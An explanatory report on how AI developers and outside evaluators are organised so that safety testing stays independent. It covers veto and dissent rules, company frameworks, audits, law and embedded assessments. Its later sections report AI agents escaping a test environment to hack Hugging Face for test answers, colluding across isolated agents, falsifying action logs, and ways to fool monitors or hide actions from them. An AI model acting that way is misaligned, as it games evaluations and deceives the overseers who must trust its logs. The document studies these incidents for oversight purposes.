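Opponents of a veto object first that it makes it unclear who is responsible for safety. If the evaluation team can block a model, the people who built it may treat the team's approval as proof of safety and look less hard for faults. After an accident, the head of product can blame the testers for approving the model, while the testers can blame the head of product for pressuring them to approve it. NASA's managers made a similar argument about letting another office pay for safety.

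A veto can also make testing defensive. Suppose the probability that a model is dangerous is *p*. An evaluator who approves a dangerous model suffers blame *B*, and one who blocks a safe model suffers blame *D*. The evaluator does better to block when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*D*, which means when

*p* > *D*/(*B* + *D*).

If *B* is 50 and *D* is 2, the evaluator blocks any model with more than about a 4% chance of being dangerous. If a dangerous launch would harm the company by 50 and a needless delay by 10, the company should block a model only when that chance is above about 17%. Between 4% and 17%, the evaluator protects their own reputation by blocking models the company would do better to launch. Developers who expect this may also stop telling testers about problems early, since any admission could block the launch.

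The calculation changes when it includes harm to people outside the company. If a dangerous launch would do them another 450 in harm, the total is 500 and the right threshold is 10/510, or about 2%. The evaluator who seemed too cautious is then slightly too lenient, so critics of defensive testing need to specify whose losses they are counting.

A company can also design a veto that avoids much of the blurring. The fictional company already fixes its thresholds before testing starts, so failing a minimum test can stop the launch automatically, without the lead personally deciding to block it. Only the board committee can allow an exception, and the members who vote for it sign their reasons. The head of product still has to certify that the model is safe to sell, whatever the testers conclude. An automatic veto doesn't help with dangers that no test anticipated, so the lead would need the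 power to delay the launch for those.

When a failed test automatically stops a launch, the argument moves to earlier stages, because the sponsor has more reason to seek an easy test, a high threshold or a generous reading of a borderline result. The veto's effectiveness therefore depends on the evaluators' access to evidence and their control over the tests.

### Rules for drafts, dissent and silence

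A company has to keep drafts to show who changed a finding. It should save the first complete draft in a file that nobody can alter, and record who asked for each later change and why. An internal auditor could then check whether most of the changes favoured the sponsor. Company lawyers may object that old drafts can turn up in lawsuits, and testers may write more timidly if they expect strangers to read their first drafts. The company could let only the auditors and the board committee see the drafts, and delete them after a fixed number of years unless there is a dispute.

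Drafts don't help when the lead and a tester disagree. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission lets employees who disagree with a document put their reasons in writing, and keeps those reasons and management's answer in the document's file. The fictional company could let any tester attach a signed page to the final report and bar anyone else from editing that page. A signature makes the objection more credible and lets readers question the tester, but it also exposes the tester to blame from the sponsor. Junior testers may stay silent unless they can send the same page to the committee in confidence.

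A right to an answer doesn't entitle dissenters to a different decision. The US State Department has had a formal dissent channel since 1971, and its policy planning staff must answer the messages, usually within about two months. In 2016, 51 diplomats used it to call for military strikes against the Syrian government. The memo leaked to the press, and the policy didn't change. The diplomats may have been wrong, and if the channel always changed policy, dissenters would in effect have a veto.

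The most important part of a deadline is what happens when someone misses it. If the head of product doesn't answer a serious finding within five working days, the finding should go to the committee automatically, and the launch should wait until the committee has dealt with it. Otherwise the head of product could let the launch go ahead by not answering. The lead also needs a committee member's telephone number and permission to call it without telling the head of research first. To prevent calls about minor complaints, the charter can reserve this channel for failed minimum tests, restricted access and disputed changes to a report.

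A whistleblower channel is for cases where these routes have failed or the people who run them are the problem. Inside the company, reports should go to someone who manages neither the testers nor the launch. A tester may also need to go to a public authority, and some new AI laws protect testers who do. Outside evaluators can sometimes negotiate a right to publish. Dzakovic's complaint produced an official finding, but only after the attacks, and he said he was later given menial work. Whistleblowing also leaves one person to decide whether the company's answer is bad enough to risk a career over.

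## How AI developers place their internal evaluation teams

The companies that build the most capable AI models have published rules for turning test results into release decisions. At OpenAI and Anthropic, specialists test models and advise executives, who make the decision, and a body outside management has some power to intervene. Google DeepMind names several review bodies but has been less clear about which could stop a release.

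### OpenAI

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version), testers look for dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. They start with automated tests whose warning levels the company has set in advance. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, whose members come from different parts of the company. The group can conclude that the model is above or below the threshold, or ask for a deeper investigation, such as red teaming by experts. If the model is above the threshold, the group also judges whether the planned safeguards are good enough. It then makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leaders, who decide.

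The warning levels only inform the group's overall judgement, so it can still find reasons to discount a test. The group has also committed to recommending further steps that are as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible". A company can reasonably want that, but it means the reviewers know what their sponsors hope for before they see any results.

The board's Safety and Security Committee, created in May 2024, sits above the executives. According to OpenAI (2025), it can delay a release until the company has resolved safety concerns. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was an original member but left in September 2024. The committee now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Under terms OpenAI agreed with Delaware's attorney general in October 2025, the committee can halt a release even if the model is within the company's own thresholds, and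 its chair can't sit on the board of the for-profit company. The committee therefore has a veto, unlike the Safety Advisory Group, which can only advise. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, lists both bodies as still in place.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has outside experts grade developers in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The index recommends that OpenAI's leaders lose the ability to override the company's Safety Advisory Group. That would give the group a veto too, and executives would have more reason to influence who joins it. An override is much less dangerous if the committee learns of it before the launch than afterwards, so automatic advance notice might achieve most of what the institute wants.

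OpenAI paused internal activities involving its unreleased model Astra on 7 August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. It did so because evaluations had suggested that Astra might reach "Critical", the framework's highest level, for cyberattacks. By 1 September, when it published *Path to Astra*, OpenAI had concluded that Astra was its first model at that level.

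In this case, the executives acted on unwelcome news from the evaluators. But in July OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to get the answers to the test they were taking. Executives would have found it hard to ignore a warning about cyberattacks after that, so the pause is weaker evidence of how they would treat a warning when there had been no recent incident.

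OpenAI may also give evaluators a say much earlier. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documents before continuing any large run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. Researchers have more at stake in a training run than the people who sell the product, who have the most at stake in a launch. Under such a rule, the people who most want a favourable answer would therefore often be the evaluators' closest colleagues.

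### Anthropic

Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July, the company publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. In-house experts assess the risks and draft the report, and other staff criticise it. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with the models. They send their decision, the report and the staff's criticisms to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's directors and whose members have no financial stake in the company.

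Directors receive the report with the criticisms from the drafters' colleagues, but normally after the decision has been made. The board and the trust have to approve a report only if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that its models add little to the danger rivals' models already pose.

Similarly, OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that it announces the change, remains stricter than the rival and does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. This exception will appeal to a sponsor in a hurry, who can use it to justify a launch without disputing any test results. Under Anthropic's rule, such an argument at least goes before trustees who gain nothing from the launch.

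Anthropic's responsible scaling officer proposes changes to the company's responsible scaling policy, interprets it, approves launches, ensures there are enough resources to carry out the policy, and receives reports of violations. The investigators of the Columbia disaster criticised NASA for giving one official a similar mix of roles. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, so the person responsible for the safety rules also helped to lead the research.

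Anthropic has some protection against a biased officer. Staff can report a breach, anonymously if they wish, to an executive who does not report to the officer, and complaints about the officer can go to a board member. At least 200 employees also receive the final Risk Report without redactions, so any of them who knew the original version of a finding could notice if a sponsor had softened it.

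About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures. The reviewer does not focus on whether Anthropic's conclusions were right, so a biased evaluation could pass if it followed every required step. The trust gained a stronger check in April 2026. According to Anthropic (2026), it can now request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers.

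### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, divides the work among several bodies. According to Google (2026), the laboratory's Launch Review forum approves model releases, and an Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Futures Council brings together senior Google managers and board members of Alphabet, Google's parent company. AGI usually means AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people.

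Google DeepMind's undated web page *Responsibility & Safety* lists two more bodies. The Responsibility and Safety Council advises research and product teams and checks projects against Google's AI principles. Its chairs are Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, a vice president. Shane Legg, a co-founder and the chief AGI scientist, leads the AGI Safety Council. Under the February 2025 version of the company's safety framework, these councils were among the bodies that could approve a plan for dealing with a model that had reached a warning threshold.

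Having several bodies could make it harder for one sponsor to control the outcome, but it could also let each body assume that another is responsible for saying no. The Future of Life Institute found it unclear which of them could halt a release independently of executives, and asked Google to appoint an executive risk officer and arrange an independent audit. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) gained a governance section in April, but an outside commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, described the section as thin and the framework as still reliant on internal judgement.

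### Meta, Microsoft and xAI

The Future of Life Institute's panel of seven experts graded AI companies on governance and accountability, which includes their legal structure and treatment of whistleblowers. Anthropic got a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, Meta a D+ and xAI an F. These grades do not measure whether evaluators are independent, and they depend partly on how much a company discloses. xAI did not answer the institute's survey, which may partly explain its F.

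The panel found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and no procedure linking failed tests to release decisions. It thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable as written. But Meta had enforced an agreement not to criticise the company, and an evaluator there might reasonably pay more attention to this enforcement than to the policy.

Microsoft was not among the nine companies in the index. Its framework, published in February 2025, leaves the final decision on deploying a high-risk model to the executives responsible for AI governance or their delegates. The framework is also subject to internal audit and board oversight, so Microsoft formally has a third line that could examine how its evaluators work. Microsoft does not disclose how often its auditors have done so.

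### What the three leading developers disclose

In this table, "not disclosed" means that the company has not made its arrangement public. It may still have one.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting line | Specialist leads report to the head of safety; the Safety Advisory Group reviews results | In-house experts draft; the chief executive and responsible scaling officer approve; the experts' own managers are not disclosed | Launch Review forum approves releases; the testers' own managers are not disclosed |
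| Protection from removal | Not disclosed | Not disclosed for evaluators; staff who report breaches have protection from retaliation | Not disclosed |
| Protected funding | Not disclosed | The responsible scaling officer oversees resources; no minimum disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Rotation | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Escalation | Any employee can raise a concern; a board committee can delay a release | To the officer, an executive outside the officer's line or, for complaints about the officer, a director | Several councils, one of which includes Alphabet directors; power to halt a release unclear |
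| Publication | Results and reasons for major releases, with redactions | Risk Reports every three to six months, with each redaction disclosed | Safety reports and model cards |

Outsiders can learn much more about who receives an evaluation report than about how the company treats the person who wrote it. Secrecy about the technology does not explain this gap, because a company could publish its rules for dismissing evaluators or paying them in shares without revealing anything about its models. Companies may not have such rules, and they may also think of evaluators as researchers, who would not normally have them.

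### Dissolved teams and shorter tests

In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company dissolved the team in May 2024, soon after both its leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that the company had put products ahead of safety. OpenAI said it was integrating the work into its wider research. In October 2024 it also disbanded a team that advised on its readiness for more powerful AI. That team's leader, Miles Brundage, later co-wrote the proposals for outside audits of AI developers. Neither team's main job was testing models before release, but the Superalignment team's experience gave testers little reason to rely on promised resources.

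OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain those risks. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, and described the change as streamlining before a public share sale. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said it had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all of whom reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

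According to both accounts, senior staff now handle the risks by subject, but they differ on whether a team remains. The evaluators' independence depends more on who sees all the results together than on what the group is called. If only the head of safety now sees them all, a single manager can decide how to weigh three separate findings together. If the specialists previously worked under a head of preparedness who could argue with the head of safety, OpenAI has lost that source of disagreement. Its legal framework of May 2026 listed the two as separate posts, and its reply in August mentioned only one.

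In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to examine some models, compared with several months for earlier ones. A person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI said automation had made its tests more efficient, and its head of safety systems said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

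Both could be right, because a program can repeat a known test thousands of times in an afternoon, but finding an ability that nobody thought to test for can take people weeks of experimenting. OpenAI treats the result of any single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower limit on what users might achieve. Giving testers less time is likely to put that limit further below what users could actually achieve.

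In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed the first year of its policy and disclosed that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late, and that some evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model make several attempts and keeping the best. It thought there was little risk that it had substantially underestimated its models. The company lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six so that testers would not have to rush. The missing techniques would have made models look weaker than they were, but an evaluation team controlled by its sponsor would have had little reason to disclose the omission.

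Staff doubts became public again on 24 November 2026, when Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

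Unnamed employees who talk to reporters may not be typical, and Axios did not report whether these employees had objected through official channels. At Anthropic, staff criticisms of a Risk Report should reach the board. If many employees doubt that a model is safe but the board receives no criticisms, the directors should ask why.

OpenAI also faces a lawsuit that California filed in November 2026. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the attorney general alleges that 80 incidents showed a loss of control and that the company's culture put growth ahead of safety. A court would have to examine internal records to decide whether anyone had pressured the evaluators.

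### Who decides whether a rule applies?

A sponsor doesn't need to change a test result if the company can decide that the rule doesn't cover the model. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes three disputes over whether a rule applied. Gallagher writes from the Midas Project, a watchdog that campaigns for stricter rules, but includes the companies' explanations.

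In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity. Gallagher reads the Preparedness Framework as requiring safeguards against misbehavior by the model itself at that level. OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the standard. It said the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. It had no robust way to test for that ability. Outside commentators Steven Adler and Zvi Mowshowitz thought the wording was clear.

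The same month, Google upgraded Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that spends longer on hard problems. The upgraded mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after a material increase in performance. A spokesperson first said Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had done further tests and found Deep Think safe to launch. A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher suspects Deep Think was already running on the new model. Google's statements don't confirm this or fully rule it out.

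xAI's case involved a number. Its framework of August 2025 barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. The company explained that it had designed the model for coding, so the limit did not apply. Gallagher objects that a coding agent acts on its own more than a chatbot does, which makes dishonesty more dangerous. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just inside the limit.

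The tests may have been honest in all three cases, and xAI published the score that broke its limit. But in each dispute, the company that wanted to release the model also interpreted the rule, and no outside body could settle the question before launch. NASA's managers had a comparable power when they granted waivers for thousands of critical shuttle parts. An evaluation team starts with less influence if its charter lets it measure a model but not say which rules apply.

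### When a failed test costs too much

In February 2026, Anthropic openly rewrote its policy, dropping its original commitment to pause if a model crossed certain thresholds before adequate safeguards were ready. It argued that safety depends on every developer, and that the world might end up less safe if one paused while less careful rivals carried on. In April it clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought that was right. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally.

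Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave another reason. Gallagher quotes him as saying that the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". A model that crossed the threshold would have forced a commercially devastating slowdown. Karnofsky did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements.

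This is unusually direct evidence that a safety rule can create the conditions for capture, and it comes from someone who supported both the rule and its removal. It does not show that anyone gave in. The judgements were also getting harder. That same month, Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Like the forensic experts, AI testers may be most biased where they have most discretion, so it is risky to rely on a subjective test when crossing the threshold would burden the developer.

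Dropping the automatic pause may therefore make evaluators more honest. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, points out that a Risk Report lets the company signal that it considers the industry's risk unacceptably high even if it decides to proceed. An evaluator can write this without preventing a launch. But the Gujarat audits suggested that a finding without consequences may not change anyone's behaviour.

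A company could try to keep its evaluations both honest and consequential by separating the people who judge the evidence from those who would suffer from a failed test. It could also make the consequences smaller and more gradual, for example by restricting who can use a model after a borderline result instead of stopping everything. A sponsor would then gain less from a threshold set just above the model's measured ability. Nobody has tested whether graduated consequences would reduce the pressure that Karnofsky described.

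### Internal audit for AI developers

Jonas Schuett, who earlier applied the three lines model to AI, argued in a later paper that developers of frontier AI need internal auditors who report to the board. These auditors could find weak risk management, give directors a more accurate picture of the danger, and act as a contact point for whistleblowers. Schuett also noted that audits slow people down, that senior managers can capture the auditors, and that the benefits depend on whether individual auditors can recognise bad practice. Gomez and colleagues, citing the same paper, add that independence may be hard to preserve in fast-moving, founder-led companies.

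Gomez and colleagues then describe what such auditors could examine. One option is the models themselves, for instance whether tests for dangerous abilities reflect how a model really behaves. Another is the systems around a model, such as access controls, logs and incident response plans. A third is governance, meaning who can approve a release, who can override a safety body and whether warnings reach the board.

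Audits of models give the most direct evidence about danger, but their findings go out of date quickly, specialists are scarce, and the work can delay a release. Ordinary computer-security auditors can do much of the work of auditing systems, which change more slowly than models. Governance audits are the cheapest, and their findings stay current longest. Doing all three costs the most but lets auditors notice when, for example, a board has a good escalation procedure yet receives no accurate test results through it.

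Governance is a good place to start looking for sponsor capture. An auditor in the fictional company could ask who set the number of attempts and whether anybody changed it after the first results, without having to repeat a hundred attacks on a practice network. But an auditor who knows little about AI could miss a test that was weak from the start, and would need a specialist to recheck a sample of the tests.

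Staffing involves a similar compromise. In-house auditors know the company and are less likely to leak its secrets, but they depend on it for their salaries. An outside firm looks more independent but has to be given sensitive information. Gomez and colleagues favour an in-house chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists. Because that executive would control which secrets each specialist saw, the post would be an obvious target for capture.

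Audits could be yearly, every few months, after particular events or continuous. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that a major model appears about every 110 days, so a yearly audit would cover about three models that were already released. They recommend different intervals for different subjects. A company might review its governance yearly but check evaluations at every major release.

Auditors need information ranging from organisation charts and written procedures to staff interviews, incident records, computer logs and the models themselves. Greater access means they can give a more reliable opinion, but it also increases the risk of leaks. Gomez and colleagues suggest tiers of access, secure rooms from which nothing can be removed, and permissions that expire. These measures protect the company from careless auditors, but a company could also use security as a reason to withhold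 an embarrassing log. A rule that every refusal goes to the board would give auditors some protection against this.

Neither Schuett nor Gomez and colleagues tested these design proposals at an AI developer. In the experiments on corporate auditors, reporting to an audit committee did not reliably make people franker, which is a reason for caution. Internal audit would still fill a gap, because Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone checks how AI developers' governance works as a whole, as opposed to testing particular models or computer systems. Brundage and colleagues want outside auditors to examine governance as a whole too, including how companies make safety decisions.

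### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on the makers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Companies can show compliance by following the voluntary Code of Practice. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, so it has to show compliance another way.

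Commitment 8 of that chapter requires a signatory to decide who oversees serious risks, who manages them, who monitors that work, and who assures the board or an equivalent body that the work is adequate. The code suggests a chief audit executive or a head of internal audit for the last role. It also calls for enough staff, money and computing power for the people in all these roles. Gomez and colleagues note that the code leaves companies free to decide how to organise and staff the assurance work.

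OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to address both European and Californian law. The board of OpenAI Ireland, the subsidiary that provides OpenAI's models in the EU, oversees serious risks for the purposes of European law. Legal and compliance staff review whether the company follows its processes, and OpenAI assesses the framework at least once a year. Important changes go to the OpenAI Ireland board and to the Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI does not name an internal audit function in the document, though it may have one. A parent company usually appoints its subsidiary's directors, so they may find it hard to challenge a release that the parent has already approved.

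California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to describe the internal governance that ensures they carry it out. The law does not require an independent audit. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which Gallagher considers trivial for companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

The law's whistleblower rules may matter more to evaluators. They cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which describes many evaluators. A developer may not forbid or punish a report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with power to investigate. The protection applies if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic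 risk, or that the company has broken the law. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with officers and directors at least quarterly.

If a manager cut a test from a hundred attempts to ten, the tester would struggle to show a catastrophic danger. This law defines that as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. But the law also requires developers to follow their own published frameworks, so evaluators can safely report more when those frameworks are precise. If the framework promised a hundred attempts, the tester could report the cut and have legal protection.

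Companies therefore have a reason to keep their legal frameworks vague. Gallagher criticises Anthropic for complying with SB 53 through a separate document that is much thinner than its Responsible Scaling Policy and attaches no binding safeguards to its risk levels. Anthropic says it wants to keep the policy focused on the most serious dangers and deal with differing legal requirements elsewhere. OpenAI also has two documents, and says its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law (OpenAI, 2026). An evaluator who reports a breach of a purely voluntary promise must rely on the company's own protection against retaliation.

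Illinois's SB 315 provides for a yearly independent audit. At the current pace of releases, a yearly auditor could check whether a company's process worked but could seldom stop a particular model. Gallagher notes that an auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own framework will pass a company that wrote itself an easy one.

A bill in the US Congress, the FRONTIER Act, tries to address that objection. *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) supports the bill's plan to license outside organisations to judge whether a company's framework keeps catastrophic risk within acceptable limits. Its main argument is that the public learned of the Hugging Face break-in, and of similar intrusions by Anthropic's models, because the companies chose to disclose them. Anthropic found its incidents only when it reviewed its records months later.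 An outside organisation would have needed access to those records to find them sooner.

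## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

Until 2026, outside evaluators usually tested an AI model remotely, through access much like a customer's. They could see what the model did, but very little of how the company's staff used and supervised it. An embedded evaluator works inside the company, with nearly the same access to systems, staff and documents as an employee.

Suppose the fictional AI company lets two people from an outside nonprofit work in its offices. The head of research can't promote or dismiss them, and they own no shares in the company. They can compare the evaluation team's report with the logs it is based on. If a manager has cut a test from a hundred attempts to ten, they may be able to say so in public, which the company's own testers can't safely do.

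Working on site also has practical advantages. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) point out in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that secret material can stay on the company's premises, that evaluators can ask the person who built the system about an odd result, and that they can start work quickly after an accident because they already know the systems.

An outside review can also lead a company to search its own records more carefully. Anthropic first checked for intrusions by its own models by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, and it disclosed three incidents in July 2026. In August, while collecting transcripts for outside evaluators, its staff found a set the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no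 other incidents as serious.

The price of embedding is a new kind of dependence, because outsiders need the company's permission to come back. In the earlier rule for hiding a flaw, the sponsor's retaliation becomes the chance *r* of losing access multiplied by the value *A* of that access, so an embedded evaluator reports when

*v* + *qL* > *rA*.

With the earlier illustrative numbers and a 10% chance of discovery, the left side is 7. If access is worth 30 and a harsh report has a 20% chance of ending it, the expected loss is 6 and the evaluator reports the flaw. At 30%, the loss is 9 and the evaluator leaves the flaw out. A contract that the company can't cancel over a finding reduces *r*, at least until it comes up for renewal. Other developers will also read the report and may decide not to invite the evaluator.

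### Three weeks at Anthropic

Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that studies the dangerous abilities of AI systems, has most of the experience so far. In March 2026 one of its staff, David Rein, spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat some of the systems that monitor the company's internal AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks such as writing and running code. Charnock and colleagues call this the first embedded assessment of a leading developer's internal systems. Anthropic gave Rein substantial access and made staff available to answer questions.

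Rein found several weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about, according to METR (2026). The company fixed one within a day and some of the others later. Rein suspected that 5 to 20 more basic flaws remained, and found that simple tricks could reliably fool the AI monitors that review agents' work.

Rein expected the monitoring to catch at least some attacks by a badly misaligned model within days or weeks, but to miss others. Rein estimated a success rate of about 20% when disguising harmful actions from one of the stronger monitors. At that rate, someone who made ten independent attempts would almost certainly be caught at least once, but about two would get through.

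Anthropic's agents were much worse attackers than Rein. In one test, models sorted 32 ideas for getting around the company's controls into good and bad. The best model got about 19 right (59%), a score that random guessing would match or beat about one time in five. A human specialist scored about 90% on a sample of 12. Rein concluded that much of the monitoring's protection came from the agents not knowing how it worked, so that protection could weaken as models learn more about the company.

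METR judged that none of the weaknesses severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's published risk report on the model. Outsiders can't fully check that judgement. Rein's 26-page report went to Anthropic, and some METR staff saw a redacted version, though METR published more detailed findings in May. One person also had time to examine only part of the system, and Charnock and colleagues note that METR's account mentions no test of how staff respond when a monitor raises an alarm.

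### Six days at OpenAI

METR's next visit came after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI invited Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, to study the agents' behaviour. They planned to spend two days on site at the end of July. OpenAI had them back for two days in early August to clear up questions about the data, and for two more in mid-August, when it gave them a fuller set of transcripts because they had pointed out gaps.

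Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reported that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how their test's automated scorer worked, and less to steal the answers. In roughly 7% of the transcripts the team evaluated, agents had falsified parts of the record of their actions. The falsifications were small, but they give evaluators reason not to treat a company's logs as a neutral account.

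OpenAI set the study period, 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI excluded earlier incidents during training, the agents' later compromise of its own infrastructure, and its investigation and planned repairs. The team could therefore describe what the agents did but could not judge whether anyone at OpenAI had ignored a warning. Charnock and colleagues add that the team could not query the model involved or directly access infrastructure data.

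The team also had too many transcripts to read, about 1,300 very long ones, so it delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

OpenAI published its own 37-page account on the same day as the outside evaluators' report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the outside assessment informed the company's analysis. The evaluators had not seen OpenAI's account beforehand, and checking it was not part of their job, so their involvement is not an endorsement of it.

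METR accepted no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of the work. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning in the published report, compared with over 100 in the private version. METR could state whether it thought any important redaction remained unexplained, and it reported none beyond those noted in the text.

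The team also revised the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after comments from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction. They stood by their substantive conclusions.

This is a rare first-hand description of the anticipation the Defense Science Board warned about. Nobody needed to threaten the team, which wanted to keep investigations like this one possible. The admission speaks well of the team's honesty, since a captured evaluator would have had strong reason to leave it out. But readers can't tell which passages would otherwise have been blunter. A trusted outsider could find out by comparing the first draft with the published report.

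METR and Redwood each had another researcher inside OpenAI at about the same time. From 21 July to 11 August, the two researchers tested the company's system for monitoring its agents. They were always accompanied and used OpenAI devices that stayed on the premises. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they found several new weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but the researchers had not checked the fixes.

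OpenAI received a 61-page report on that exercise, and the public got a broad summary. Under the agreement, the researchers could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. They said they expected more transparency in future.

### Bargaining over the right to publish

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators who could publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would give evaluators "employee-like access", and OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence".

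Two people familiar with the private negotiations told Reuters, in a report carried by The Indian Express, that as recently as 5 October both companies had sought strict control over what evaluators could publish. One of them said Anthropic's position in some of the talks appeared to have softened by 8 October. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. They had discussed having employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

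Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it did not seek to approve whole reports, that it normally redacted confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose major redactions. Reuters had also seen a contract that barred evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

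Anthropic confirmed in its reply that some evaluators would need its approval to publish, so it would have a veto even if the anonymous accounts reflect one side's frustration with hard bargaining. A new evaluator has to earn the right to publish freely from the company it is evaluating, which gives it a reason to make its first reports agreeable to that company.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and leading AI executives signed in late September, includes independent evaluation as one of its four safety measures. It does not specify who chooses the evaluators, what they may see or who controls their reports. The accord is one page long, and Trump has called it "morally binding". UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI among the companies that signed.

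Evaluators proposed their own terms. The AI Evaluator Forum set out minimum conditions that month, and more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed the evaluators' public letter. The letter called for evaluators to control their own findings, have broad access to the companies and be protected from retaliation. In October, METR added that evaluators should be able to interview staff in private, publish promptly and disclose redactions and limits on access. Evaluators have an interest in these terms, since wider access makes their work more valuable. They also have little power to insist on them, because a developer can invite a less demanding evaluator.

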